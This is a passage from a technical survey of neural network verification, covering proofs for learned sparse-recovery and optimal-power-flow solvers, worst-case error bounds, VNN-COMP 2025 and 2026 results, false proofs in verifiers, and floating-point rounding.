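According to the introduction, the paper studies how the smallest non-zero value affects training and verification, but the experiments appear to use only 0.5. This gap is significant because smaller values bring different supports closer together. We expect proofs to be much harder at 0.1, and many real signals have entries that small relative to the largest.

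Bunel and colleagues also don't report training time or how many training runs failed. With a 100% success rate, each network could have come from the first attempt or been the best of fifty. The proofs are equally valid either way, but the second case would require much more training. The paper also omits how many parts the verifier examined, what hardware it ran on, and the largest problem on which it failed, so readers can't tell whether length 50 is close to the method's limit or just where the experiments stopped.

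### Later work

Nobody appears to have repeated these experiments or extended them to longer signals. The most closely related verifier is for image classifiers. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) proves that a classifier's output stays the same when an attacker changes up to a fixed number of pixels in a given image. With five pixels in a 28 × 28 image, the attacker can choose from about 2.4 trillion sets of pixels, roughly a million times the number of supports for a signal of length 50.

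They tested eleven networks at this setting and left out images with known successful attacks. With a limit of 30 minutes per image, their verifier completed 641 of 740 proofs, compared with 375 for the best earlier tool. With six pixels, the verifier's success rate fell from 87% to 57%.

Deng and colleagues compare the splitting rule in FocusBranch with the one for sparse recovery. Suppose there are five positions and two non-zero entries. Under the rule for sparse recovery, the part whose first non-zero position is 4 contains only the support {4, 5}, because positions 1 to 3 must be zero. In FocusBranch, the part for position 4 leaves the other positions free, so it contains {1, 4}, {2, 4}, {3, 4} and {4, 5}. This larger part is harder to prove, but one proof covers all four supports. The verifier can also cover {1, 4} by proving the part for either position 1 or position 4. Fixing the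 skipped positions at zero gives slightly tighter bounds, but then only the part for position 1 covers {1, 4}.

The numbers don't apply directly to sparse recovery, since these proofs cover small changes to one image with one correct label. Still, they suggest that a better splitting rule could extend the sparse recovery proofs well beyond length 50.

*Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026) verified a network that reconstructs images from noisy radio signals. It proved a limit on the reconstruction error over a stated range of noise. In tests with real radios, the largest error was 0.082, below the proven limit of 0.128. Unlike the sparse recovery proofs, this proof covers noise, but it doesn't show that any image is recovered exactly.

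Very simple networks can be proved correct mathematically, without a verifier. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) study a one-layer network that recovers the support of a signal whose entries are all 0 or 1. They give a computable criterion for whether the network recovers every support with a given number of non-zero entries. Before the final ReLU, each output is a linear function of the signal, so Algorithm 2 could also find that function's exact minimum and maximum without splitting. The networks for sparse recovery need branch and bound because they have several layers and handle a range of values.

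Several groups have proved networks exactly correct on other tasks. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, restricted a network's internal states to a finite set, which let them prove that it had learned classical algorithms correctly for any test data. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) describes training a network, extracting a discrete model from it by a fixed rule, and verifying that this model matches the intended algorithm. The proof covers the extracted model, and extending it to the network requires further assumptions.

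In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) used no training. They gave a language model a plain description of each task, and it wrote a program that set the weights of a small network. They proved 12 of 15 such networks exactly correct on every input in a stated domain, one of them after correcting a single constant. Each proof took about a minute or less. One network checks whether 16-digit card numbers are valid, and the proof for all 10¹⁶ possible numbers took 0.1 seconds because it only had to cover 145 internal states.

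These proofs are fast largely because the weights are small whole numbers or simple fractions and the tasks have a known step-by-step rule. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that an ordinary program would be simpler if only the rule were needed. Sparse recovery has no comparable rule that is both fast and always right, so training is still needed to find suitable weights.

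## Optimal power flow: bounding the worst error

Optimal power flow is the problem of finding the cheapest way to run a power grid's generators while meeting the demand at every bus, keeping each generator within its range and not overloading any line. It extends economic dispatch by including the lines that carry the power. Grid operators and electricity markets solve the problem repeatedly with slightly different demands, which suits a learned solver. The neural network takes the demand at each bus and returns a plan for the generators.

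Optimal power flow has two common versions. AC optimal power flow, the full problem, uses the real equations for alternating current, in which power depends on products of voltages. It is non-convex and often slow to solve. DC optimal power flow, the linear version, fixes every voltage at its nominal magnitude and ignores line losses and reactive power. The flow on each line is then a weighted sum of the power entering and leaving at the buses, and the problem becomes a linear program. This is much easier to solve, but a plan that meets its limits may still violate the real ones.

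### Why a yes-or-no proof usually fails

In sparse recovery, each output only needs the right sign, and a correct network keeps every logit some distance from zero. Optimal power flow has no such margin, because the cheapest plan usually runs some part of the grid at its limit. For example, the cheapest generators tend to run at full capacity, so a prediction that is even slightly too high exceeds what they can produce.

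Suppose two generators can each produce up to 100 megawatts, the first is cheaper, and demand d lies between 60 and 150 megawatts. The best plan uses the first generator for everything up to 100 megawatts. Suppose a network has learned

p₁ = d − 0.9·max(0, d − 95)

and the second generator supplies the rest. At a demand of 150, p₁ is 100.5. The network breaks the limit for every demand above 145, so no verifier can prove that the limit always holds. But the worst-case violation is only 0.5 megawatts, which an operator might accept.

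For this reason, most work on power grids focuses on how large a violation can get. The violation caused by any allowed demand pattern is a lower bound on the worst case. A relaxation of the neural network gives an upper bound. If the two bounds are equal, the worst case is known exactly.

### Exact worst cases with mixed-integer programs

In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) computed worst cases for neural networks that solve the linear version of the problem. They wrote each network as a mixed-integer linear program and used a standard solver to find the largest constraint violation.

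The example above has one ReLU unit, h = max(0, d − 95), whose pre-activation lies between −35 and 55. Four constraints and a variable b, which must be 0 or 1, describe it exactly:

h ≥ 0

h ≥ d − 95

h ≤ 55b

h ≤ d − 95 + 35(1 − b)

If b is 0, h must be 0 and d can be at most 95, so p₁ is at most 95. If b is 1, h equals d − 95, and p₁ reaches 100.5 at d = 150. The solver compares the two cases and returns a worst-case violation of 0.5. For a larger network, the solver uses branch and bound to avoid trying every combination of cases.

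Venzke and colleagues tested seven grids with 9 to 300 buses, letting each load vary between 60% and 100% of its maximum. For each grid, they trained five networks with three hidden layers of 50 units, using 80,000 solved cases for training and 20,000 for testing. These are the generator violations on three of the grids, in megawatts, averaged over the five networks:

| Grid | Average on test cases | Largest in all 100,000 cases | Worst case |
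|---|---|---|---|
| 39 buses | 0.71 | 51.9 | 270.6 |
| 118 buses | 8.21 | 149.4 | 997.8 |
| 300 buses | 15.33 | 474.5 | 3,658.5 |

On the 118-bus grid, the worst-case violation is almost a quarter of the maximum total demand and nearly seven times the largest violation among 100,000 cases. On the 57-bus grid, the solver found that no allowed demand overloads any line.

In about half of the 35 networks, the worst generator violation occurred at the slack generator. This generator covers whatever demand the others leave, and the network doesn't predict its output, so the errors in all the predictions for the others add up there.

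The demands that produced the worst cases lay at the edges of the allowed range, much as the hardest sparse signals tended to be corners. On three grids, Venzke and colleagues narrowed the range of each load by 8 percentage points at both ends, and every worst case fell below 20% of its original value. They therefore suggest training a network on a wider range of demands than it will face in use.

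They describe their worst cases as exact, but the results cover only demands for which certain ReLU units keep a fixed state. To make the program smaller, they fixed every unit that was always on, or always off, throughout the training and test data, which was more than half of the units. A demand pattern outside the data could switch one of these units, and the program would miss it.

Venzke and colleagues also measured how far a plan can be from the best one. The optimum of a linear program satisfies a known set of conditions, and adding these to the mixed-integer program lets the solver compare the network's plan with the optimum. On the 118-bus grid, a generator's predicted output could be wrong by 266% of its range, but the extra cost never exceeded 1.6% of the cost at full load. These programs are harder to solve, and for grids with 162 and 300 buses, the solver didn't finish within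 three hours.

### Retraining on the worst input

In *Ensuring DNN Solution Feasibility for Optimization Problems with Convex Constraints*, Zhao, Pan and colleagues (2021) obtained yes-or-no proofs for the linear version of optimal power flow by tightening the limits in the training problems. A limit of 100 megawatts might become 93, for example. A network that imitates plans made under the tighter limit can then be wrong by up to 7 megawatts and still respect the real one.

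The limits can't shrink too far, because every demand must still have a workable plan. In the two-generator example, a demand of 150 megawatts needs at least 75 from one of the generators, so both limits can shrink by at most 25%. Zhao and colleagues calculated this maximum for grids with 30, 118 and 300 buses and got 7.0%, 16.7% and 21.6%. They used 7% for all three.

With tightening alone, all the plans for 10,000 test cases stayed within the original limits. But an exact search over all demands between 115% and 130% of their default values found violations of up to 0.7%, 44% and 253% on the three grids. The worst demands were again at the boundary of the allowed range.

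Zhao and colleagues then repeated the following steps:

1. Use a mixed-integer program to find the demand pattern with the largest violation.
2. If the network exceeds the tightened limits by no more than the amount of tightening, stop. The original limits then hold for every allowed demand.
3. Otherwise, sample about 100 demand patterns within 1% of the worst one and solve them under the tightened limits.
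4. Add these solved cases to the training data, train again and return to step 1.

This resembles the adversarial training of Bunel and colleagues. The main differences are that an exact solver finds the worst input, which AutoPGD can miss, and that the training set keeps all the earlier bad cases. The last round also serves as the proof, and in that round an upper bound on the error below the threshold is enough, even if the solver hasn't found the exact worst case.

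The procedure needed at most 52 rounds and produced, for each grid, a network proved to respect all the limits. On average, the plans cost 0.03%, 0.43% and 0.07% more than the optimum, and the networks were 87 to 220 times faster than a conventional solver. Zhao and colleagues also trained networks to minimise only the worst violation, ignoring cost. These networks also respected all the limits, but their plans cost up to 2.42% more than the optimum.

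The range of demands was fairly narrow, and the proofs cover only the linear version. Zhao and colleagues point out that their plans might be infeasible under the full equations, for instance because the linear version ignores line losses.

### Putting the worst case into the loss

A simpler approach penalises violations on the training examples. In *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow* (2021), the penalty reduced exact worst-case generator violations by at least 25%. But in *Minimizing Worst-Case Violations of Neural Networks*, Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2022) found that such a penalty did little on larger grids, lowering the worst-case violation on the 118-bus grid only from 2,374 to 2,334 megawatts.

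They therefore added the worst-case error to the loss. It is hard to calculate how this error changes with the network's weights, because a mixed-integer program has no convenient gradient. In each round, they solved the program once to find which ReLU units are on at the worst demand, then held those states fixed. This leaves a linear program, and software can calculate how its answer depends on the weights.

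In the two-generator example, the network's weight w is 0.9. At the worst demand of 150, the unit is on and the violation is 50 − 55w, or 0.5. Raising w to 0.91 removes the violation. In a larger network, an update can move the worst case to a different demand, so the next round has to solve the mixed-integer program again.

Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis used small networks, with three hidden layers of 15 units, and applied the worst-case term only to the weights of the last layer. They trained some networks on solutions of the linear version and others on solutions of the full problem. Generator limits involve only the network's outputs, so the mixed-integer program stays linear in both cases. The worst-case generator violations, in megawatts, were as follows:

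| Grid | Linear version, ordinary training | Linear version, worst case in loss | Full problem, ordinary training | Full problem, worst case in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 buses | 741 | 419 | 42 | 0 |
| 57 buses | 1,708 | 361 | 13 | 6 |
| 118 buses | 2,374 | 1,801 | 8,679 | 4,659 |
| 162 buses | 12,202 | 6,985 | 13,342 | 10,305 |

The average error on test cases stayed the same or fell slightly. For the full problem on the 39-bus grid, the worst-case violation reached zero, which proves that the network never breaks a generator limit. The calculation left out line flows and voltages, so it doesn't prove that the network's plans are safe. On the two larger grids, the remaining violations for the full problem were larger than each grid's total maximum demand.

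Solving a mixed-integer program in every round also slowed training to one to two hours, compared with three to five minutes for an ordinary network. A faster variant started from a trained network and adjusted it to reduce the worst case, while discouraging changes to the weights that mattered most for accuracy. It cut the worst case by 20% to 30% in an extra 10 to 15 minutes.

### Larger grids

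In *Scalable Exact Verification of Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Optimal Power Flow*, Nellikkath, Chatzivasileiadis and colleagues (2024) extended exact verification to grids with up to 2,869 buses, still for the linear version of the problem. They improved both the upper and lower bounds on the worst error.

For the lower bound, they ran projected gradient ascent from the 50 worst cases in the data and gave the results to the mixed-integer solver as a starting point. For the upper bound, they used α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2025 competition, to tighten the range of each ReLU's pre-activation. The numbers −35 and 55 in the example are the ends of one such range. If the ranges are too wide, the solver's relaxations are loose and it has to examine far more cases.

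The networks clip each generator's output to its limits, so their errors show up as a mismatch between total generation and total demand. After five hours, the bounds on the largest mismatch, as a percentage of maximum demand, were:

| Grid | Worst case in the data | Found by attack | Solver's lower bound | Solver's upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 buses | 6.24 | 13.64 | 14.39 | 14.39 |
| 793 buses | 8.68 | 28.89 | 29.71 | 61.76 |
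| 1,354 buses | 24.48 | 24.67 | 24.69 | 24.69 |
| 2,869 buses | 11.91 | 23.00 | 23.01 | 77.75 |

The upper and lower bounds meet on two grids, so the worst-case error there is known. On the other two, it could be anywhere in a wide range. The attack came close to the worst case on the first two grids, so the true value on the others is probably closer to the lower bound than to the upper one, but this isn't proven.

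The number of buses alone doesn't determine how hard verification is. The solver settled the mismatch in about two hours on the 300-bus grid and 147 seconds on the 1,354-bus grid, but failed on the 793-bus grid, although all three neural networks had hidden layers of the same size. The tighter ranges were essential, because with ranges from interval bound propagation, the upper bound for the 300-bus grid was still 41.33% after five hours.

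### Bounds for the full problem

Line flows and voltages are harder to bound in the full problem because they depend on the network's outputs through non-linear equations. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikath and colleagues, 2025) addresses this for grids with 57, 118, 300 and 793 buses. Unless stated otherwise, the results below come from the revised version of the paper, which was first released in October 2025.

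The study compared two kinds of network. The first, a power network, predicts the active power and voltage of each generator, which an operator sets. A separate program must then solve the power-flow equations iteratively to find the line flows and the remaining voltages. The verifier can't handle that program, so it can verify only the limits on the network's own outputs.

A voltage network predicts the real and imaginary parts of the complex voltage at every bus. Direct formulas then give the other quantities from these voltages. Currents are weighted sums of the voltages, and power is a sum of products of voltages and currents. The verifier can bound all of these, but it needs relaxations for the non-linear steps.

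One non-linear step is the size of a voltage or current with parts a and b, which is √(a² + b²). Giraud and colleagues replace it with an upper limit made of simpler operations:

max(|a|, |b|) + 0.414·min(|a|, |b|)

For parts 3 and 4, this estimate is 5.24 instead of 5, and it is never more than about 8% too high. Four linear inequalities, called McCormick relaxations, bound the product of two quantities with known ranges. If a voltage lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and a current between 1 and 2, then at the midpoint of both ranges the inequalities bound the product between 1.45 and 1.55, while the true value is 1.5. This gap grows quickly as the ranges widen.

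#### The training loss

The loss has three terms. The first penalizes differences from solved examples, the second penalizes limit violations on those examples, and the third grows with the amount by which guaranteed bounds over the whole range of demands exceed the limits. Giraud and colleagues compute these bounds for each generator output, voltage and line flow using α-CROWN, the fast form of backward bound propagation without splitting.

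This is a form of certified training, described earlier for image classifiers. It avoids solving a mixed-integer program in each round, so it can handle much larger networks than the 2022 method.

The penalty averages over the whole system, so a few large violations can remain. In the voltage network for the 118-bus grid, the bounds for more than 70% of generator limits fell below 0.5% of the generator's capacity, but one generator still had a bound of 10.83%.

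#### From a property checker to a bound

After training, α,β-CROWN computes the final bounds with branch and bound. It is designed for yes-or-no checks, such as whether a violation stays below a given threshold for every allowed input. Giraud and colleagues use binary search over the threshold to find a bound.

Suppose the verifier has already proved that a violation never exceeds 8. The search might continue like this:

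| Question | Verifier's answer | What is now certain |
|---|---|---|
| Is it always at most 4? | Proved | The worst case is at most 4 |
| Is it always at most 2? | Counterexample with 2.3 | The worst case is at least 2.3 |
| Is it always at most 3? | Out of time | Nothing new |
| Is it always at most 3.5? | Proved | The worst case is at most 3.5 |

When a check times out, the search treats the answer as no and tries a higher threshold. It ends with a range of 3 to 3.5, but only the upper bound of 3.5 is certain, and the true worst case could still be 2.3. Time-outs therefore never make the upper bound wrong, but they can leave it far too high. Giraud and colleagues set time limits of 100 seconds for the two smaller grids and 300 seconds for the two larger ones.

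### Reading the 793-bus result

The largest improvement was for the voltage network on the 793-bus grid, where the bound penalty lowered the certified limit on active-power violations from 3,820 to 4.66 per unit. One unit is normally 100 megawatts on these test grids, so the limit fell from about 29 times the grid's total nominal demand to about 466 megawatts.

It would be easy to conclude that the penalty made the network 800 times safer. The largest violations on the test cases suggest otherwise. This table gives active-power violations for the voltage networks, in per unit:

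| Grid | Test maximum, no penalty | Test maximum, with penalty | Certified bound, no penalty | Certified bound, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 0.10 | 0.30 | 68.89 | 0.73 |
| 118 buses | 1.21 | 1.48 | 70.98 | 2.32 |
| 300 buses | 3.80 | 3.70 | 171.85 | 17.20 |
| 793 buses | 0.75 | 0.76 | 3,820 | 4.66 |

The true worst case lies between the test maximum and the certified bound. On the 793-bus grid, it is between 0.75 and 3,820 without the penalty, and between 0.76 and 4.66 with it. These ranges overlap, so we can't tell which network has the smaller worst violation, and their test maximums are almost identical. With the penalty, however, we can rule out violations above 4.66, which is valuable to an operator even if the network's behaviour hardly changed.

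Much of the 3,820 probably comes from loose bounds rather than real error. Giraud and colleagues attribute the huge bounds to the time limits and to relaxations that "explode" in networks trained without the penalty. The formulas for current widen the bounds further, because a tiny voltage difference produces a large current on a line with very low reactance (its opposition to alternating current). In their example, a voltage error of 0.01 per unit becomes a current error of about 50. The formulas amplify real errors in the same way, so some of the 3,820 could be genuine.

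These bounds may have little to do with test performance. In the first version of the paper, the unpenalised voltage network for the same grid had a certified bound of 86 and a test maximum of 3.44. In the revised version, the test maximum is much lower, but the bound is 44 times higher.

Giraud and colleagues also narrowed the range of demands until it was almost a single pattern. Nearly all the bounds for power networks then fell close to zero, but large bounds remained for voltage networks. With demand almost fixed, a tight bound would be close to the violation at that one pattern, so they attribute the large bounds to the non-linear formulas and their relaxations.

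The paper states that it is the first to verify all operational constraints of a large network. This means that the verifier bounded the violation of every type of limit, not that the network respects them all. For the voltage networks, the certified violation was zero only for line flows on the 57-bus grid. On the other grids, the penalty lowered the bounds on line-flow violations by factors of 7 to 18.

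On the 793-bus grid, the certified bound on voltage violations fell from 53 to 0.35 per unit. The new bound still allows a voltage to be outside its limits by up to 35% of the nominal value, and Giraud and colleagues acknowledge that it may need to fall further before operators could rely on it. They are less concerned about generator violations, because an operator can cap a generator at its limit but cannot directly cap voltages and line flows, which follow from the physics of the grid.

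### What the bounds cost

Training the voltage network for the 793-bus grid took 1.42 times as long with the penalty as without it (28.3 hours versus 19.9). For the 57-bus grid, it took only 1.12 times as long. The penalty made almost no difference to training time for the power networks.

The penalty also reduced accuracy. The predicted voltages imply how much power each bus receives, which should equal the demand there. On the 793-bus test cases, the match at individual buses fell from 89.5% to 84.9% for active power and from 81.7% to 72.0% for reactive power. Errors at different buses partly cancel, so the match for active power over the whole grid fell only from 99.2% to 98.7%. Accuracy fell much less on the 57- and 118-bus grids, and on the 300-bus grid the match at individual buses improved slightly.

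The voltage network's speed makes some of this tolerable. On the 793-bus grid, it was about 60,000 times faster than the conventional solver, while the power network was only 140 times faster because it still needs the power-flow program. But a plan that doesn't deliver the right power to each bus has to be repaired before use, which takes time.

The first version of the paper tested two repairs, mostly with unpenalised networks. Starting a conventional solver from the voltage network's prediction cut solving time by 39% on the 57-bus grid but only 3% on the 793-bus grid. Moving the prediction to the nearest feasible plan gave a cost 84% above the optimum on the 793-bus grid, or 41% with the penalised network. The hybrid solver for economic dispatch, which checks each plan and falls back on a classical method, looks more practical at present for applications that can tolerate an occasional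 delay.

### How this differs from sparse recovery

In the power problem, the 793-bus grid has 503 loads, each with active and reactive power, so about 1,000 inputs can vary at once, compared with five in sparse recovery once the support is fixed. This is far too many for input splitting, so the verifier has to split on activations instead, and it runs out of time long before it has covered enough cases.

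The specification is also weaker than in sparse recovery, where getting every sign right means finding the correct support. A plan can respect the grid's limits without being cheap or even useful. For example, a voltage network could return the same moderate voltages for every demand. The voltages and line flows would stay within their limits, with a certified violation of zero, but the plan wouldn't account for customers' needs. Giraud and colleagues measure cost and the match with demand only on test cases, so their certified bounds don't rule out a poor plan. The distance-to-optimum calculation by Venzke and colleagues comes closer to a full specification, but only for the linear version of the problem and small grids.

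The outcomes also differ because some problems tolerate more error than others. Sparse recovery has a gap between zero and the smallest non-zero value, and Bunel and colleagues could prove every property. Zhao and colleagues created a similar gap by tightening the limits, and also obtained complete proofs. Their method is difficult to extend to the full problem because it must first calculate how far the limits can shrink. A solver that stops early still gives a safe underestimate when the limits are linear, but when they are non-linear it may overestimate how far they can shrink, leaving some demands with no workable plan to learn from.

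## How verification results are reported and how they can be wrong

Each verifier run has one of three results. "Proved" means the verifier's bounds cover every allowed input, and "refuted" means it found a counterexample. "Unknown" means it did neither, usually because it ran out of time but sometimes because it crashed.

Many tools print "unsat" or "sat" as the result. The standard file format describes a counterexample rather than the property itself, so "unsat" (short for "unsatisfiable") means that no input fits the description and the property holds.

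Anyone can check a refutation by running the network on the counterexample. A "proved" result is much harder to check, because it covers infinitely many inputs and most verifiers output only the verdict.

### Summary figures

The share of properties proved is the most common summary, but it can be very misleading for a learned solver. Suppose a network handles signals of length 50 with five non-zero entries, and a verifier proves 95 of its 100 properties but runs out of time on the rest. Exactly 50 of the properties apply to each signal, one per position, and the network's answer is guaranteed to be correct only if the verifier has proved all 50.

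Suppose the verifier has proved 95% of the properties, and the open ones are the "off" properties for positions 1 to 5. At least one open property applies to every signal that is zero at any of these positions, so those signals are not certified. The only certified signals are those that are non-zero at all five, which is one support out of 2,118,760. If the open properties are instead the "on" properties for the same positions, the certified signals are those that are zero at all five, which is 1,221,759 supports, or 58%.

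The first case is more realistic, because "off" properties took longer to prove in every experiment by Bunel and colleagues. When every "on" property is proved, the five correct positions always get positive logits, so the only possible error is an extra positive logit. An answer with exactly five positive logits must therefore be right. The user can count the positive logits and call a slower solver when there are more than five, although the network then no longer guarantees an answer within a fixed time.

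Verified accuracy, the usual figure for image classifiers, is easier to interpret because each property concerns a different image. Suppose a network classifies 80 of 100 test images correctly. An attack succeeds on 15 of these, the verifier proves robustness for 55, and 10 remain unknown. The verified accuracy is 55%, the accuracy under attack is 65%, and the true robust accuracy lies between them. Giving the verifier more time can only narrow this gap. Each of the 55 proofs is useful without the others, but none covers an image outside the test set.

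Average time to proof depends on how a report counts runs that time out. Suppose one tool proves nine properties in 10 seconds each and reaches the limit of 1,000 seconds on the tenth, while another takes 50 seconds on each of the ten. The first tool's average is 10 seconds if we leave out the time-out and 109 seconds if we count it as 1,000, so it can look faster or slower than the second. Only the second tool proves all ten properties, so a fair report gives the number of time-outs next to the average or uses a cactus plot.

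A certified bound, like those for power grids, is most informative next to the largest violation that anyone has found.

### The 2025 competition

Researchers have compared verifiers at an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. The competition uses standard formats, ONNX for networks and VNN-LIB for specifications. The organisers run every tool themselves on rented computers of equal cost, and the teams choose their tools' settings before the final tests are public.

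Each test, called an instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances, with a total time limit of about six hours. This limit affects how many verdicts are "unknown". One benchmark has 186 properties of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. The original proofs took from seconds to days, but in 2025 each tool had 116 seconds per property.

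A correct verdict, whether a proof or a counterexample, scores 10 points. A wrong verdict loses 150 points, which cancels fifteen correct ones, and a time-out, a crash or "unknown" scores zero. If a tool is right with probability p, it scores 10p − 150(1 − p) points on average by answering, which is positive when p is above 93.75%. The penalty discourages wild guesses, but a tool that is right 95% of the time still gains by answering.

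The organisers usually don't know the correct answer in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation counts as correct only if its counterexample works when the organisers run the network on it. This is sensible, since a counterexample is easy to supply and check. But it also means a false proof earns 10 points if no other tool finds a counterexample.

Seven tools completed the 2025 competition. As Kaulen and colleagues report, α,β-CROWN won with 1,566.9 points out of a possible 1,600, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and PyRAT with 1,228.4. Each benchmark counts equally, with 100 points for the best tool. These are the verdicts in the main track:

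| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Wrong, exact check | Wrong, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,493 | 1,082 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,382 | 1,055 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,074 | 1,018 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 926 | 946 | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 747 | 354 | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | 810 | 786 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 1,122 | 317 | 55 | 437 |

The "proved" and "refuted" columns use the exact check. The wrong verdicts include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs.

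### Borderline counterexamples

The last two columns differ because the organisers scored the competition twice. They had found that the same counterexample could break a property on one computer and satisfy it on another, because the computers rounded differently. One scoring required a counterexample to fully break the property when the organisers ran it, while the other allowed it to fall short by up to 10⁻⁶.

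Because of this tiny tolerance, 382 of SobolBox's "proved" verdicts became errors. SobolBox infers these verdicts from a search, so they were never real proofs. But 19 of NNV's proofs also became errors, which dropped NNV from fifth place to sixth, behind nnenum.

Some of these 19 verdicts may have been correct. Suppose a property requires z > 0 and the smallest value of z over all allowed inputs is 0.0000005. The property is true, and a verifier can prove it. But with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, the input that gives this value still counts as a counterexample, even though it satisfies the property.

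The penalty also had little effect on SobolBox's overall score, which fell from 593 to 529 although its 382 extra errors should have removed 57,300 points before scaling. By comparison, the largest benchmark that Kaulen and colleagues describe had 1,080 instances, worth 10,800 points. The small drop makes sense only if a benchmark score can't fall below zero, which isn't in the printed rules. In that case, a tool that makes hundreds of errors on one benchmark loses only its score on that benchmark.

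Kaulen and colleagues concluded that the competition needed a better rule for borderline counterexamples and stricter tests of soundness. They also proposed scoring against the true answer wherever the organisers know it in advance.

### The July 2026 competition

The organisers presented the next results in Lisbon on 24 July 2026. Thirteen tools took part, and the main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN won again, with 2,344.0 points out of 2,400. It resolved 3,164 instances (94%), proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182.

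A newcomer called Vibecheck came a close second with 2,278.6 points. Its developers, Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, made it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. PyRAT was third and NeuralSAT fourth.

Under the rule that replaced the disputed tolerance, a counterexample's input must satisfy the specification exactly, and the organisers compute the network's output with fixed software versions. If that output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and any reported proof of the property is counted as wrong. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool that reported the counterexample still gets its 10 points, but other tools' proofs still count as correct, so contradictory verdicts can both earn points.

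Eight tools had wrong verdicts in the main track:

| Tool | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

Ladner and colleagues don't separate false proofs from faulty counterexamples, although a false proof can put a bad network into service, while a faulty counterexample wastes the user's time. Agate's developer says that a last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid, which probably explains many of its errors. Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, Bright and n2v had no wrong verdicts, but under the burden-of-proof rule this means only that no other tool refuted their proofs.

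The winner's 94% success rate depends heavily on which instances the organisers included. Many were easy enough for SuperSimple, which does no splitting, to resolve 1,551 instances, or 46%. One new benchmark deliberately includes harder properties, which α,β-CROWN had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds. The 94% therefore doesn't predict how often the winner would succeed on a new problem.

One benchmark tests whether learned solvers for AC optimal power flow keep violations of the power balance and of the limits on lines, generators and voltages below a threshold when demand varies around a known case. The proposers chose the threshold and the range of demand partly by testing whether a simple attack could break this property. The benchmark is therefore a good test for verifiers, but proving the property doesn't show that the network meets the limits a grid operator would set.

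### False proofs

A verifier can wrongly return "proved", as happened in the 2023 competition. One benchmark used vision transformers, which are image classifiers more complicated than plain ReLU networks. Its proposers had removed most instances for which an attack found a counterexample, and none of the competing tools refuted any of the rest. The verifier Marabou returned "proved" for all of the remaining instances. Zhou and colleagues report that these results later turned out to be unsound because of a problem in how Marabou used an external solver.

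With no counterexample available, comparing the tools could not expose the error. This was the reason for SoundnessBench, the set of networks with planted errors. Zhou and colleagues ran four verifiers on the 206 errors that strong attacks had missed, with a limit of 100 seconds each. Since every one of these properties is false, any "proved" verdict reveals a bug. They counted these false proofs:

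| Verifier | False proofs | Networks affected |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on activations | 10 | Two with average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | 7 | The same two |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on activations | 10 | The same two |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 4 | The same two |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | One with tanh units, two vision transformers |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | None |
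| PyRAT | 0 | None |

Average pooling is a layer that replaces neighbouring values with their mean. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT compute their bounds with the same software library, auto_LiRPA, so Zhou and colleagues suspect that one bug caused the errors in both. Agreement between two verifiers that a property holds is good evidence only if they don't share the code that computes the bounds. The clean results are also limited because neither PyRAT nor the 2024 version of Marabou could run on the vision transformers.

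None of the false proofs involved networks made only of fully connected and ReLU layers, the kind that Bunel and colleagues use. But a verifier for sparse recovery also needs its own routines for minimising over sparse signals and for splitting supports, which these benchmarks don't test. A developer could test these routines by changing one constant in the last layer of a proved network until the network just fails on a chosen signal. A correct verifier could then return "refuted" or "unknown", but "proved" would reveal a bug.

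Another verifier can also be run on a few thousand random supports as an independent check. Once the support is fixed, the allowed signals form an ordinary box, which any standard verifier can handle. This would catch a serious error in the bounds, though it wouldn't repeat the proof.

A proof can also be valid but prove the wrong property. The first version of VNN-LIB had no precise grammar, so each team wrote its own parser, and the parsers accepted slightly different files. The format also couldn't express some properties. For example, it didn't support sines and cosines, so the power-flow benchmark's proposers had to put the formulas for the violations in the network file, where an error would give a valid proof of the wrong property. The 2026 competition introduced VNN-LIB 2.0, which has a formal grammar and supports non-linear operations. Every benchmark in the main track had a version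 in the new format.

### Rounding inside the verifier

Even a verifier without bugs can be wrong, because it usually works with floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A bound that should be slightly negative can therefore come out slightly positive, and the verifier then reports a false proof.

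Directed rounding prevents this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the true value always stays between them. PyRAT can do this on an ordinary processor but not on a graphics processor, because the software it uses there gives no control over the direction of rounding.

*Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (Tsao and Talbot, July 2026) presents JET, a solver that uses directed rounding on graphics processors. JET computes a range for every unit and works backwards from the output condition to narrow these ranges. If it can't rule out a box of inputs, it tests the midpoint as a possible counterexample, then halves the box along its widest side. Boxes narrower than 10⁻⁶ go on a list of unresolved cases, and JET reports a proof only if this list is empty at the end.

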